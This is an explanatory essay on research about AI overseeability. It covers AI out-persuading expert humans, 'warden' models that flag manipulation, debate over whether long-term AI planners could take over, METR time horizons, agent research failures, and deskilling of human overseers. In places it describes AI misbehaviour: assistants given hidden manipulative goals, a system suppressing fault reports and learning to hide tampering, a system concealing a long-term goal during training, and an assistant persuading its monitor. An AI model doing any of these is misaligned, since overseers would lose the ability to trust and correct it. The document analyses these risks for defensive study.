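Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments on how well current AI systems persuade people, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI system about a topic unrelated to politics.

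The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than the control conversation, and AI moved it 4.6 points further than they did. For the next experiment, 43 of the debaters returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They improved by only one point, which could be chance, and AI still led by 4.1 points.

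The advantage came mainly from volume. The AI's messages averaged 294 words and arrived in less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length at human speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of about 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were almost completely unable to tell when a persuader was making things up.

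The researchers also recruited professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. On policy questions, AI beat 19 of them by 5.9 points. In the last experiment, AI and 18 canvassers tried to persuade people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the firm had raised more than £800,000. The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with the control conversation, and Claude Opus 4.6 by 21.3 pence.

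Most of these effects did not last. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. This is reassuring for public opinion but less so for oversight, because an engineer who approves a package may have no chance to reconsider once the effect wears off.

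The participants were also members of the public talking to strangers about politics and charity. Professional reviewers who know the subject and expect the system to be wrong may be harder to persuade. AI's lead was smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points, compared with 7.0). How much power a system could gain by manipulating people is a separate and disputed question, but one wrong approval can do harm even if the system has no larger plan.

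Hackenburg and colleagues' speed limit suggests a safeguard, though they did not design it as one. The railway could restrict the system to short written answers, each tied to a line of code or a measurement, and give the engineers time to look up that line or measurement. The system may still be as persuasive as a coached champion debater, and the engineers would lose some useful information, but they would have about 12 claims to check in a conversation instead of 37.

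### An adviser on the judge's side

Another possible defence is to give the judge an AI adviser. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tests a "warden", a second language model that reads a conversation as it happens and privately warns the user about signs of manipulation. The warden can't block anything, so the user still decides.

In one experiment, 120 people each made four decisions with help from an AI assistant. In two of the four, the assistant had a hidden goal, such as getting the user to hire the weaker candidate or choose a fund with a high broker's fee. Some people had a warden, a second AI model, for all four decisions, and the others had none. The assistant achieved its hidden goal 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one, even though the warden (Gemini 2.5 Flash) was a weaker model than the assistant (Gemini 3 Flash).

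This is good evidence that an adviser can help without being as capable as the system it watches. Recognising that a broker keeps steering the conversation toward one fund is easier than steering it well. The warden reduced manipulation by 38 to 45 percentage points in three of the four tasks, but by only 19 points in the hiring task, a reduction that could be due to chance. There, it also tended to mistake an honest discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for manipulation. An adviser may therefore help least with questions that have no clear standard, where an overseer is also most exposed to persuasion.

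False alarms matter more when manipulation is rare. With honest assistants, the warden reduced the share of good decisions by 8.6 percentage points. If 10 of every 1,000 conversations involved a manipulative assistant, the warden would prevent between three and four bad decisions and spoil about 85 good ones. If all mistakes were equally bad, the warden would be worth using only when at least one conversation in five was manipulative. But some of the spoiled decisions did little harm. For example, users who refused an honest assistant access to a folder usually offered to send it the specific files instead. A warden is still most useful for decisions where being manipulated would be far worse than being too cautious.

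A success rate of 30.4% is also high for a system that can keep trying. If five attempts were independent, at least one would succeed about 84% of the time. The warden reads everything the assistant writes, so an assistant with information about the warden could try to persuade it as well as the user. Wachowiak and colleagues gave their assistants a hidden goal but did not train them to get past a warden, so a system trained to do that might succeed more often.

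The railway would be safer with evidence that the system's arguments can't change. The engineers could ask for the wear model's forecasts of how far 200 particular cracks will grow in the next three months, store them where the system can't alter them, and send inspectors to measure the cracks. If the forecasts are wrong, the engineers could reject the model without understanding its statistics or hearing the system defend them. A model that is right about three months may still be wrong about ten years.

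## Planning over months and years

The railway can check a three-month forecast of crack growth before acting on it, but it can't know whether a ten-year plan was good until it has carried the plan out. If an AI system could plan over years far better than people, each part of its work might look reasonable when the engineers received it, while the whole plan led to an outcome they would never have agreed to. Many accounts of losing control of AI assume that it has this kind of advantage in long-term planning.

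In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (November 2022), the computer scientists Barak and Edelman doubt that any AI system will have an overwhelming advantage over people in long-range strategy. They do expect AI to surpass people in software engineering, hacking and at least parts of science.

### The argument from short-term AI

Their argument has three main premises:

1. The contest that matters is between an AI system with long-term goals and people who have help from AI systems with short-term goals.
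2. The world is chaotic, so extra skill brings smaller returns as plans get longer.
3. Most of AI's value comes from work that people can judge on its own, and systems with short-term goals can do that work.

They conclude that an AI system with long-term goals would have no decisive advantage over people with AI assistants. They call a goal long-term if it takes planning on the scale of a world takeover, over long periods and among many other people. Designing a cheap bridge for a given amount of traffic is a short-term goal, because engineers can test the design before anyone builds it.

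Barak and Edelman accept that somebody may build a powerful system with long-term goals. But they doubt that such systems will be so much more useful than short-term ones that anyone without them would fall far behind. They think people would lose control only if long-term systems had such a large advantage, because otherwise people could defend themselves with short-term systems.

Barak and Edelman compare two firms in a thought experiment. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other is run entirely by AI. An adviser in the first firm might suggest selling a product at a loss to gain market share. The chief executive can understand the reason and later check whether the share has grown. To do much better, the AI firm would need a strategy with no short explanation, like a queen sacrifice in chess that only an enormous tree of moves and replies can justify.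 Its owners would have to follow it blindly until it paid off. Barak and Edelman see little or no evidence that such strategies work outside games, because unpredictable events upset elaborate plans.

They also argue that training favours short-term systems. Suppose a system receives a reward only after *H* steps, and at each step it has probability *q* of doing something that makes success impossible. Its chance of reaching the reward is (1 − *q*)ᴴ. If *q* is 1%, that chance is 37% for 100 steps but only about 1 in 23,000 for 1,000 steps, so the system would hardly ever get a reward to learn from. Developers also can't replay ten years of running a railway millions of times, as they can a chess position.

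This makes it hard to train a system directly on long plans, but a system may learn about them in other ways. Paul Christiano, who helped devise the SmartVault thought experiment, replied to Barak and Edelman's essay on LessWrong. He pointed out that language models already understand a good deal about how events unfold over long periods, although they learned it by predicting the next word.

### What chief executives' test scores show

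To support the claim that strategy depends less on raw mental ability, Barak and Edelman cite average scores from the Swedish army's entrance tests, which Dal Bó and colleagues compared across occupations. The data cover only men.

| Occupation | Score, in standard deviations above the mean | Annual earnings, in thousands of kronor |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530 |
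| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |

Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of people, who score about three standard deviations above the mean. But the army's nine-point scale ends at two standard deviations above the mean, so no group could have averaged three. Even so, the chief executives scored well below the top of the scale, and the doctors scored higher than they did while earning a third as much.

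This doesn't show that ability is unimportant to the job. Several commenters observed that companies choose leaders for many qualities, and few people have all of them. Suppose the correlation between cognitive score and suitability for the job is only 0.25, and companies appoint the most suitable man in every 1,000. The men they appoint would average about 3.37 standard deviations above the mean in suitability, but only 0.84 (0.25 × 3.37) in cognitive score. That is almost exactly the figure for large Swedish companies. Yet in this example, greater cognitive ability always makes a man more suitable, other things being equal.

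In the table, chief executives of larger companies have higher scores, which suggests that ability matters. Edelman conceded that this might be the weakest part of the essay, but added that AI assistants might give a leader whatever benefit greater intelligence would bring.

The data also cover only the human range, so we can't use comparisons of Swedish doctors and executives to work out what an AI system would gain from taking in far more information than a person can. One commenter estimated that the head of Amazon could read about 1,000 pages of reports a day, and that an AI system in the same job could take in roughly 30 million times as much.

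### Whether the assistants stay on the human side

People with AI assistants can compete with a hostile AI system only if the assistants keep helping them. Christiano thinks this dependence makes the problem quite different from restraining human criminals, because AI systems might be doing almost all the work and might not care what happens to people. If many of the assistants could achieve their goals by siding with the hostile system, people would lose most of their help.

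He suggested two ways in which developers who wanted short-term systems might end up with long-term ones. The first can happen when people judge a system by its results. Suppose the railway rewards its system for a low number of fault reports in the week after each repair, and the system learns to suppress the reports. The engineers find out months later and train it to stop. It may learn to leave the reports alone, or to suppress them only in ways the engineers will never discover. If it learns to avoid discovery, their corrections have taught it to care about what happens months ahead.

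In the second case, a system happens to acquire a long-term goal during training and behaves well so that training doesn't change the goal. Its developers would see the same good behaviour from a system whose only goal was to do the task.

In 2022, Christiano guessed that there was a 40% chance of a significant problem of the first kind and a 25% chance of a serious problem of the second kind that resisted simple fixes. Neither requires superhuman planning, so systems could acquire long-term goals even if Barak and Edelman are right about chaos.

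Edelman answered that a dishonest AI system would hurt a company much as a dishonest employee does, so the company would have good reason to act. Another commenter replied that the cheapest action is often to train away the visible symptom. Both could easily happen at the same company. The railway would stop using a system that lost fault reports, but if retraining seemed to fix the problem, it would probably start using the system again.

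Barak proposed dividing the work among separate systems, so that one suggests a change, another writes it and a third looks for bugs, each with a simple measure of success. Christiano thought this could help but compared it to laypeople overseeing senior software engineers who care only about looking good today. The systems might also go wrong together, as about 700 of OpenAI's agents did in the July attack, although the attack doesn't show that those agents had long-term goals.

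### Advantages that need little foresight

Chaos really does limit how far ahead anyone can predict. Suppose errors in a weather forecast double every two days. If today's measurement error is *ε* and the forecast is useful until the error reaches *Δ*, it stays useful for:

*T* = 2 log₂(*Δ*/*ε*) days

Measuring the weather a thousand times more accurately extends the range of useful forecasts by only about 20 days. Beyond that range, even a superhuman forecaster can do no better than someone who knows the average weather for the season.

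Vanessa Kosoy, one of the commenters, objected that wealth and technology, unlike the weather, have grown for a long time without settling into a stable range, so a lead in them can keep growing too. Barak replied that a simple rule can capture the predictable trend and that the rest is noise. He may be right about forecasting, but an advantage in growth doesn't depend on it. If one of two equally large companies grows 1% a month and the other doesn't grow at all, the first will be 3.3 times as large after ten years.

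Small advantages can also add up over many separate decisions. A side with a 51% chance of winning each of 10,000 equal and independent contests will win more than half of them about 98% of the time, even if it never plans beyond the current one. An AI system that acts in seconds and runs as thousands of instances can enter far more contests than a person can, and this may be a bigger advantage than planning further ahead.

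A system unsure of the future could also gather money and influence first and decide later how to use them. Edelman saw no reason it would do this better than people who wanted power and had short-term AI to help them, and suggested that coordination and deterrence could work against both. This is reasonable if both sides have similar speed, numbers and resources, but less reassuring if the long-term system can act faster than people can agree on a response.

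Barak and Edelman are also sceptical about social manipulation. They argue that superior intelligence doesn't help much in persuading a dog to give up a bone or a child to give up a toy. Commenters replied that people can offer the dog something better, and are better at getting the bone than another dog would be. The analogy also makes persuasion look harder than it is, since adults, unlike dogs, can follow arguments. In short conversations, AI has since moved opinion further than champion debaters did, so this is now the least convincing part of the essay, although none of those conversations was part of a plan lasting years.

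### Tactical and strategic decisions

Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* separates tactical tasks, such as guiding a missile or trading shares, from strategic ones. In tactical tasks, fast and accurate decisions bring such large advantages that competitors will be tempted to give AI direct control. Strategic decisions have higher stakes and usually leave more time, so people can ask AI systems for options and then choose themselves. For a railway, rerouting trains after a signal failure is tactical, while deciding which lines to keep for the next thirty years is strategic.

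The distinction shows where competition leaves room for human judgement, but people may not exercise it. One commenter described two possibilities for a company whose many short-term AI systems analyse everything. If the human leader combines their reports into a strategy, a leader who could absorb a hundred times as much should have an advantage. If the reports already determine the strategy, the human leader is superfluous, and the short-term systems together amount to a long-term planner. The railway's directors could gradually become superfluous in this way by always choosing the first of three options their system presents.

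In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of people and chess engines consistently beat engines playing alone. Barak and Edelman note that no major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since AlphaZero, presumably because the human half would add nothing. They have good reason to think business is less predictable than chess, but chess shows that human help to an AI can be valuable for years and then stop mattering.

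### Time horizons

The best-known measurements of how AI handles longer tasks come from METR. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses over a hundred software tasks. If *t* is the time a task takes a person, *h* the 50% horizon and *β* how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, the fitted curve has this form:

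*p* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

GPT-4 had a 50% time horizon of about four minutes in 2023. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) puts Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The interval is so wide because METR needs tasks that a model fails to find its limit, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. Claude Mythos Preview later reached at least 16 hours, about where METR considers its older set of tasks no longer reliable. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (Faster, Please!) describes the excitement over that result, despite METR's warning about noise.

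Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was only 3 hours 6 minutes. If its 50% horizon were exactly 16 hours and the same curve held for short tasks, its 99% horizon would be about four minutes. That extrapolation is rough, but it shows why a system with a long horizon can still fail often. A plan of ten three-hour stages, each with an independent 80% chance of success, would succeed only 11% of the time unless the system could notice and repair its mistakes.

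METR added much longer tasks in a November 2026 update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, the length would grow from 40 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours in about 20 months.

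Even then, METR would have measured the length of a task, not how far ahead a system can plan. A year of programming may consist of thousands of small steps, each with a test that immediately shows whether it worked. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's list of differences between its original tasks and real work. The tasks were scored automatically and involved no other agents. Few required a system to use a limited resource well, and few penalized mistakes. A ten-year plan for a railway is the opposite in every respect. Passengers change their habits, a rival bus company cuts its fares, the budget runs short, and the railway can't easily rebuild a line it has sold.

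Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show far shorter horizons on real work. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than forecasts based on METR's results implied. These data are a better guide to ordinary research work than a set of coding tests, but they are still weak evidence about plans that last for years.

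Models also showed weaknesses on METR's new open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The article attributes the gains in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning on work that a program can check. Barak and Edelman underestimated how much that method would achieve outside games, but they were right about the kind of work where it would do best.

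### Six days of research

In summer 2026, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave AI agents a long job with no automatic test of success (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, 2026). The agents had to investigate the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas of language models, and the other was about detecting when data no longer resemble a model's training data. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 to spend on the model, credits for experiments and full access to the web. Researchers who had spent months on the same questions then graded the results as if reviewing them for the conference.

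The agents handled the engineering without human help, apart from help with one bug in the software that ran them. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments. But the reviewers scored the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

Much of what went wrong was poor planning. The agent studying personas had set aside 42 hours to explore ideas but settled on one after five. The other agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours. It then argued that the problem had no solution of the kind it had sought, although it had 110 hours left to look for a new approach. An AI reviewer built into the set-up rejected every draft and identified many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. The agents responded mainly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

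GPT-5.6 Sol showed similar weaknesses when Kirgis and colleagues gave it the second question with different software, but its spending differed. It spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left, and much of that went before it began to test a promising solution on a larger scale.

Two research questions are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some core team members are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is imminent. The agents had to submit a paper, which may have encouraged them to write up a failure instead of starting again. Newer models, such as GPT-6 Astra, may do better.

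Barak and Edelman list a scientific paper among the products that people can judge on their own, so by their classification the agents failed at short-term work. This weakens the support that the results might seem to give their argument. The research questions did not become unpredictable over six days, so chaos doesn't explain the failure. The agents had enough time and received useful criticism, but didn't change course.

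Training may be able to correct that weakness. Kirgis and colleagues point out that if AI reviewers can reliably tell good research from bad, developers could use their verdicts as rewards. The researchers can't yet say whether the reviewers can do this, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have rejected them too.

### Evidence that would separate the two sides

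The two sides disagree about how much of an AI system's lead over people with AI advisers remains as plans get longer. Both expect AI to improve at long tasks, so that improvement won't settle the dispute. Researchers could test the question by having AI systems working alone and people with AI advisers run the same simulated companies for one month, one year and ten years of simulated time, with responsive rivals and unpredictable events. They would need many runs, because luck could decide any single one. The AI systems' lead should shrink over longer periods if Barak and Edelman are right, and grow if small advantages compound.

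Forecasting could test the claim about chaos more directly. AI systems and assisted people would give probabilities for events one month, one year and five years away. Their Brier scores, the average squared difference between the probability and what happened (1 or 0), would show which group predicted better over each period. An AI advantage that disappeared at five years would support Barak and Edelman's claim about prediction, but it wouldn't show that an AI company would fail to outgrow its rivals.

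METR has tried a related comparison using budgets instead of time. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which AI and people achieve the same improvement. AI is the better value only below that budget. METR tested six models on a project to train a small language model faster, where people spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The models' horizons ranged from zero to $3,300, although each could spend up to $10,000 per run. If later models have much larger horizons on open-ended projects as well, it will be harder to argue that their strength is confined to small, well-defined tasks.

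Christiano's concern about the assistants needs its own test. Developers could build a training task in which a system can tamper with its results, punish only the tampering they discover after a delay, and then secretly check whether the system has stopped tampering or has only become better at hiding it. If the system reliably stopped, the case for relying on short-term assistants would be much stronger.

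Without waiting for these results, the railway could adopt a rule of accepting a long plan from an AI system only if each stage brings a benefit that the engineers can measure and leaves them free to stop. They would have to turn down strategies whose benefits come only at the end. If Barak and Edelman are right, the railway would lose little by this rule. If they are wrong, it would fall behind railways that trust their systems for years at a time, and its directors would come under pressure to drop the rule.

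## What happens to human skill when AI does the work

If the railway's engineers work beside an AI system for years, their skills will change too. The capability gap widens when people get worse at the work as well as when AI improves, and a good AI system may make that decline more likely. The comparisons so far have mostly treated human ability as fixed.

### The irony of automation

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) described the problem in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to a human operator, who mostly watches the machine and takes over when it fails. Operators used to maintain the skills needed to take over by running the process themselves. Now they have to take over after a long time without practice, often when something unusual has gone wrong and they need more skill than normal. Bainbridge concluded that the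 most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

She reported a concern that operators at the time were relying on skills from their years of manual work, and that later operators would never have those skills. She also thought it was impossible for people to monitor a computer installed because it made better decisions than they did. That claim is too strong for forecasts people can soon check, but it is closer to the truth for forecasts of track wear over ten years.

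An overseer can get worse in four ways:

- Practised skills fade. An engineer who used to build wear models stops building them and forgets how.
- Newcomers never acquire the skill, because the system already does the work they would have learned from.
- Attention falls when a person watches something that rarely goes wrong.
- People defer to the machine's answer, even when they know enough to see that it is wrong.

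Lapses in attention and skills never learned need different remedies. A break may restore an engineer's attention, but someone who never learned to build a wear model may need years of training.

### Colonoscopies with and without AI

The best-known evidence that experts lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish centres that had introduced an AI tool for detecting these growths. The doctors used the tool only on some days. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done without AI in the three months after.

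*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reports on 19 doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures before the AI tool arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 unaided procedures afterwards.

The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani points out that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, which may have left doctors rushed or tired. The researchers didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find. The patients also differed. More of the later patients were men, who are more likely to have adenomas, so that difference should have raised the detection rate. The number of advanced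 adenomas per procedure didn't change.

Osmani also doubts that doctors with over 27 years' experience could lose real skill in three months, and suggests they may have changed their habits instead. A bad habit would do as much harm as lost skill on a day without AI, but it should be easier to correct.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no lasting loss of skill. They followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI, and measured the share of procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

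| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's results changed after AI by more than chance could explain. The experienced doctors might still have got slightly worse, but a fall as large as the Polish one looks unlikely.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade after people stop using AI. The Norwegian doctors had stopped, while the Polish doctors were still using it for other procedures. The railway's engineers would be in the same position as the Polish doctors, since they would work with the system every day and still have to catch its mistakes.

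*Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) describes a longer study, of 53 doctors over three years, that also found no decline. In procedures without AI, doctors who already found many adenomas kept improving, and the others showed no significant change. However, doctors may improve over three years anyway, which could hide a loss of skill. So the direct medical evidence that AI makes established experts worse comes largely from one disputed study.

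Aviation provides firmer evidence that unused skills fade. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites simulator tests in which pilots who relied on automation kept their manual control better than the thinking skills that manual flying requires. In a study of 126 airline pilots, recent practice was a better predictor of how well they flew a manual approach than total flying experience. The loss of thinking skills is worrying for the engineers, whose work is mostly diagnosis and judgement.

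### Newcomers who never learn

The largest long-term study of AI and learning, *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026), followed 26,811 schoolchildren in one Chinese county for up to 30 months. It compared the change in students' scores after they started using AI with the change over the same months among students who never used it.

Six months after students started using AI, their homework scores were 18% higher and their average time per assignment had fallen from 64 to 45 minutes, but their scores in monthly exams without AI had fallen by 20%. Scores eventually fell by 24% in high school entrance exams and 18% in college entrance exams. The full loss took about two years to appear, so a short study would have missed much of it.

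About 81% of the AI users finished their homework faster than the fastest non-users and still got high marks, which suggests that AI was doing it for them. Users who spent as long on homework as non-users lost little, so the damage seems to depend on whether students still do the thinking.

The students chose when to start using AI and reported the timing themselves. Because they chose, something like trouble at home might have led a student both to use AI and to do worse in exams. By June 2025 about 80% of students used AI, so those who never did may have been unusual. The estimated loss after five months of use also shrank from about 25% in early 2023 to about 16% by June 2025, which suggests some adaptation.

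Randomised experiments avoid the problem of students choosing for themselves whether to use AI, but they are much shorter. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 1,222 people worked on arithmetic or reading tasks. Those who had AI for 10 to 15 minutes and then lost it did worse and gave up more often than those who never had it. *Brainrot* (2026) describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin with 52 novice programmers. Those with AI ended up worse at understanding concepts, reading code and finding bugs, all skills that a reviewer of AI-written code needs.

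AI can also help beginners learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who trained with AI did better colonoscopies later. The study was retrospective and covered only six doctors. A tool that points out a growth may teach a trainee where to look, whereas a finished homework answer lets a student skip the exercise.

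Employers may also give newcomers fewer chances to learn. According to the Russian report on Anthropic's internal study, the junior share of technical staff fell from 27% to 9%. Because senior staff learned before AI did the work, a company can do this for years and not run short of competent reviewers until those staff retire.

### Attention and deference

Even an expert in full practice can be a poor monitor. Bainbridge cites experiments in which highly motivated people could keep their attention on a display for only about half an hour when little happened on it. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Operators of manual plants used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an engineer who has to take over an AI agent's work in an emergency doesn't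 have that time.

Deference to AI is a separate problem from loss of skill. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an experiment in which radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45% when a supposed AI gave them wrong readings of mammograms. Experience reduced the effect but didn't remove it. In another experiment, recruiters with a better AI assistant read applications less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one.

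The radiologists could still read mammograms, but they deferred to the AI. Raters in Shi and colleagues' experiments did the same within a single session. Gan and Gan cite a review which found that neither training nor instructions had prevented such deference. Telling people to be more sceptical could backfire, since radiologists in a different experiment gave good AI advice too little weight.

### Whether overseeing AI agents makes people worse at it

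*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) combines these problems into one argument, that "oversight degrades the overseer." AI agents produce more than people can follow and repeatedly ask for permission to continue. Users get tired of approving, stop looking closely and do less of the work themselves, so they gradually lose the skills they would need to spot an error.

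Human approvals could create a feedback loop if a developer counts them as a sign of success and trains on them. A tired engineer who approves any confident summary would then teach the system to write confident summaries, which would make the next engineer less likely to look closely.

Theirs is a position paper that relies on other people's research, and the support varies from step to step:

| Step in the argument | Evidence |
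|---|---|
| People accept wrong answers from automation | Experiments, including some with experts |
| Attention fails during long monitoring | Laboratory studies; for AI agents, mainly interviews and users' own accounts |
| Learners who hand over the work learn less | Short randomised experiments and the Chinese study |
| Experts lose skill by overseeing agents | No direct evidence; colonoscopy and aviation are the nearest cases |
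| Careless approvals train worse agents | No direct evidence that the whole loop occurs |

Most of this evidence concerns people who let a machine do their work, which is different from overseeing it properly. An engineer who traces how the wear model handles missed inspections is practising diagnosis, and may see more kinds of fault in a year than she would have writing her own models. The evidence supports the narrower claim that routine approval doesn't maintain the skill that real checking requires.

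The feedback loop also depends on how developers train their systems. Mitchell and colleagues note that developers are moving from human feedback to feedback from AI. This shift weakens people's ability to correct the system, but it also reduces the influence of their careless approvals.

### Skills that people can afford to lose

People have often given up skills without harm. Few engineers can still use a table of logarithms, and this has not made railways less safe. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites reviews of 79 and 54 classroom studies in which calculators improved students' mathematical skills.

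Go players have learned from machines that beat them. In 2023, Minkyu Shin and colleagues reported that professional players made better decisions and played more novel moves after AI surpassed humans at the game. The chess grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's concepts also solved more of its puzzles afterwards.

But Go players study with AI and then play their own games without it, so they must still think for themselves, and they soon find out whether they were right. An AI system used in the workplace usually replaces that practice. If the railway wanted its engineers to learn as Go players do, it would have to let them build some of the models themselves and then compare their work with the system's.

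Losing a skill does little harm if people have a reliable substitute and can check the result without the skill. Calculating logarithms by hand meets both conditions, because a calculator can do it and a second calculator can confirm the answer. Judging a wear model currently doesn't, because a second AI system may share the first one's errors and the railway may not discover them for ten years.

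### Keeping skill in reserve

Gan and Gan explain why a sensible company might let its reviewers' skills decline. In their model, people and an automated checker both help find errors. A better checker leaves fewer errors for people to find, so practice is worth less while the checker works, and the company pays for less of it.

In an illustration with invented numbers, a company with a weak checker detects 86.8% of errors while the checker works and 75.0% when it first fails. A company with an excellent checker detects 99.3% while it works but only 21.5% when it first fails, because its staff no longer practise. Even if detection stayed at 21.5% throughout each failure, the company with the excellent checker would still catch more errors overall unless its checker was out of action about 19% of the time. The loss of skill may therefore be worth accepting for ordinary errors, but not if a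 single error could be disastrous or if an AI system could wait for the checker to fail before doing something harmful.

Retraining takes too long to help when a failure occurs. Suppose the railway always needs the equivalent of ten expert engineers, loses 10% of its expertise a year, and has to wait four years for new training to take effect. By Gan and Gan's method, it goes through three annual losses before then, so it must start with the equivalent of 13.7 experts (10/0.9³).

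Some industries already require practice. American reactor operators must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts a quarter to keep active status. Those who fall short must work 40 hours under supervision before they return. Airline pilots must have made three takeoffs and landings in the preceding 90 days. Mitchell and colleagues propose similar measures for people who oversee AI, including regularly working without AI and alternating between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. The railway could have each engineer spend two days a quarter, about 3% of her working time, building a small wear model by hand.

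They also suggest planting known errors in the system's output and giving reviewers who miss them a break or more training. Bainbridge warned that operators would stop trusting a computer if someone artificially made it fail more often. The railway could avoid this by telling its engineers that some errors are planted, but not which ones. The tests would also show whether the practice was working, which nobody has yet established for overseers of AI agents.

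### From individuals to institutions

Even if the remedies work and the five engineers keep their skills, the railway might stop consulting them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power. Companies serve people partly because they need workers and customers, and governments do so partly because they need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI takes over most of these roles, institutions lose one of their main reasons to respond to what people want.

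The changes could reinforce one another. Companies that depend on AI may use their wealth to lobby for laws that favour it, and a government that gets most of its revenue from such companies has less reason to listen to its citizens. A company that kept people in charge could lose business to one that didn't. This is the passive loss of control described at the start, across a whole society.

Kulveit and colleagues rely on argument rather than measurement. Institutions already look after many people who don't work, such as pensioners, which is an obvious objection to their argument. However, pensioners vote and have working relatives who care about them, and their protection also depends on courts and ministries that people still run. The disagreement is largely about whether voting and property rights would still protect people once few were needed to run the institutions that uphold those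 rights.

RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview with the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux, identifies three ways groups of people could lose their ability to make decisions. He and the mathematician Alvin Moon modelled these three ways with social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions.

In disenfranchisement, an organisation removes people from a decision by automating it. The railway might let its system approve its own software. In AI enfranchisement, AI systems in effect join the group that decides. Suppose the five engineers decide by simple majority and the railway adds AI systems with one vote each. With four AI members, a decision needs five of the nine votes, so the engineers can still decide alone if they all agree. With six AI members, it needs six of the eleven votes, so the AI systems can decide alone and the engineers need at least one AI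 vote.

In agenda control, people keep every vote but AI chooses their options. If an AI system considers twenty plans for a railway and presents three, the directors may choose freely among those three and never learn about the other seventeen. Boudreaux calls this the most subtle mechanism. It is also the hardest for an overseer to detect, because the votes look the same as before. The directors could ask a separate team to propose a plan before they see the system's list, but only if the railway still employs people who can write one.

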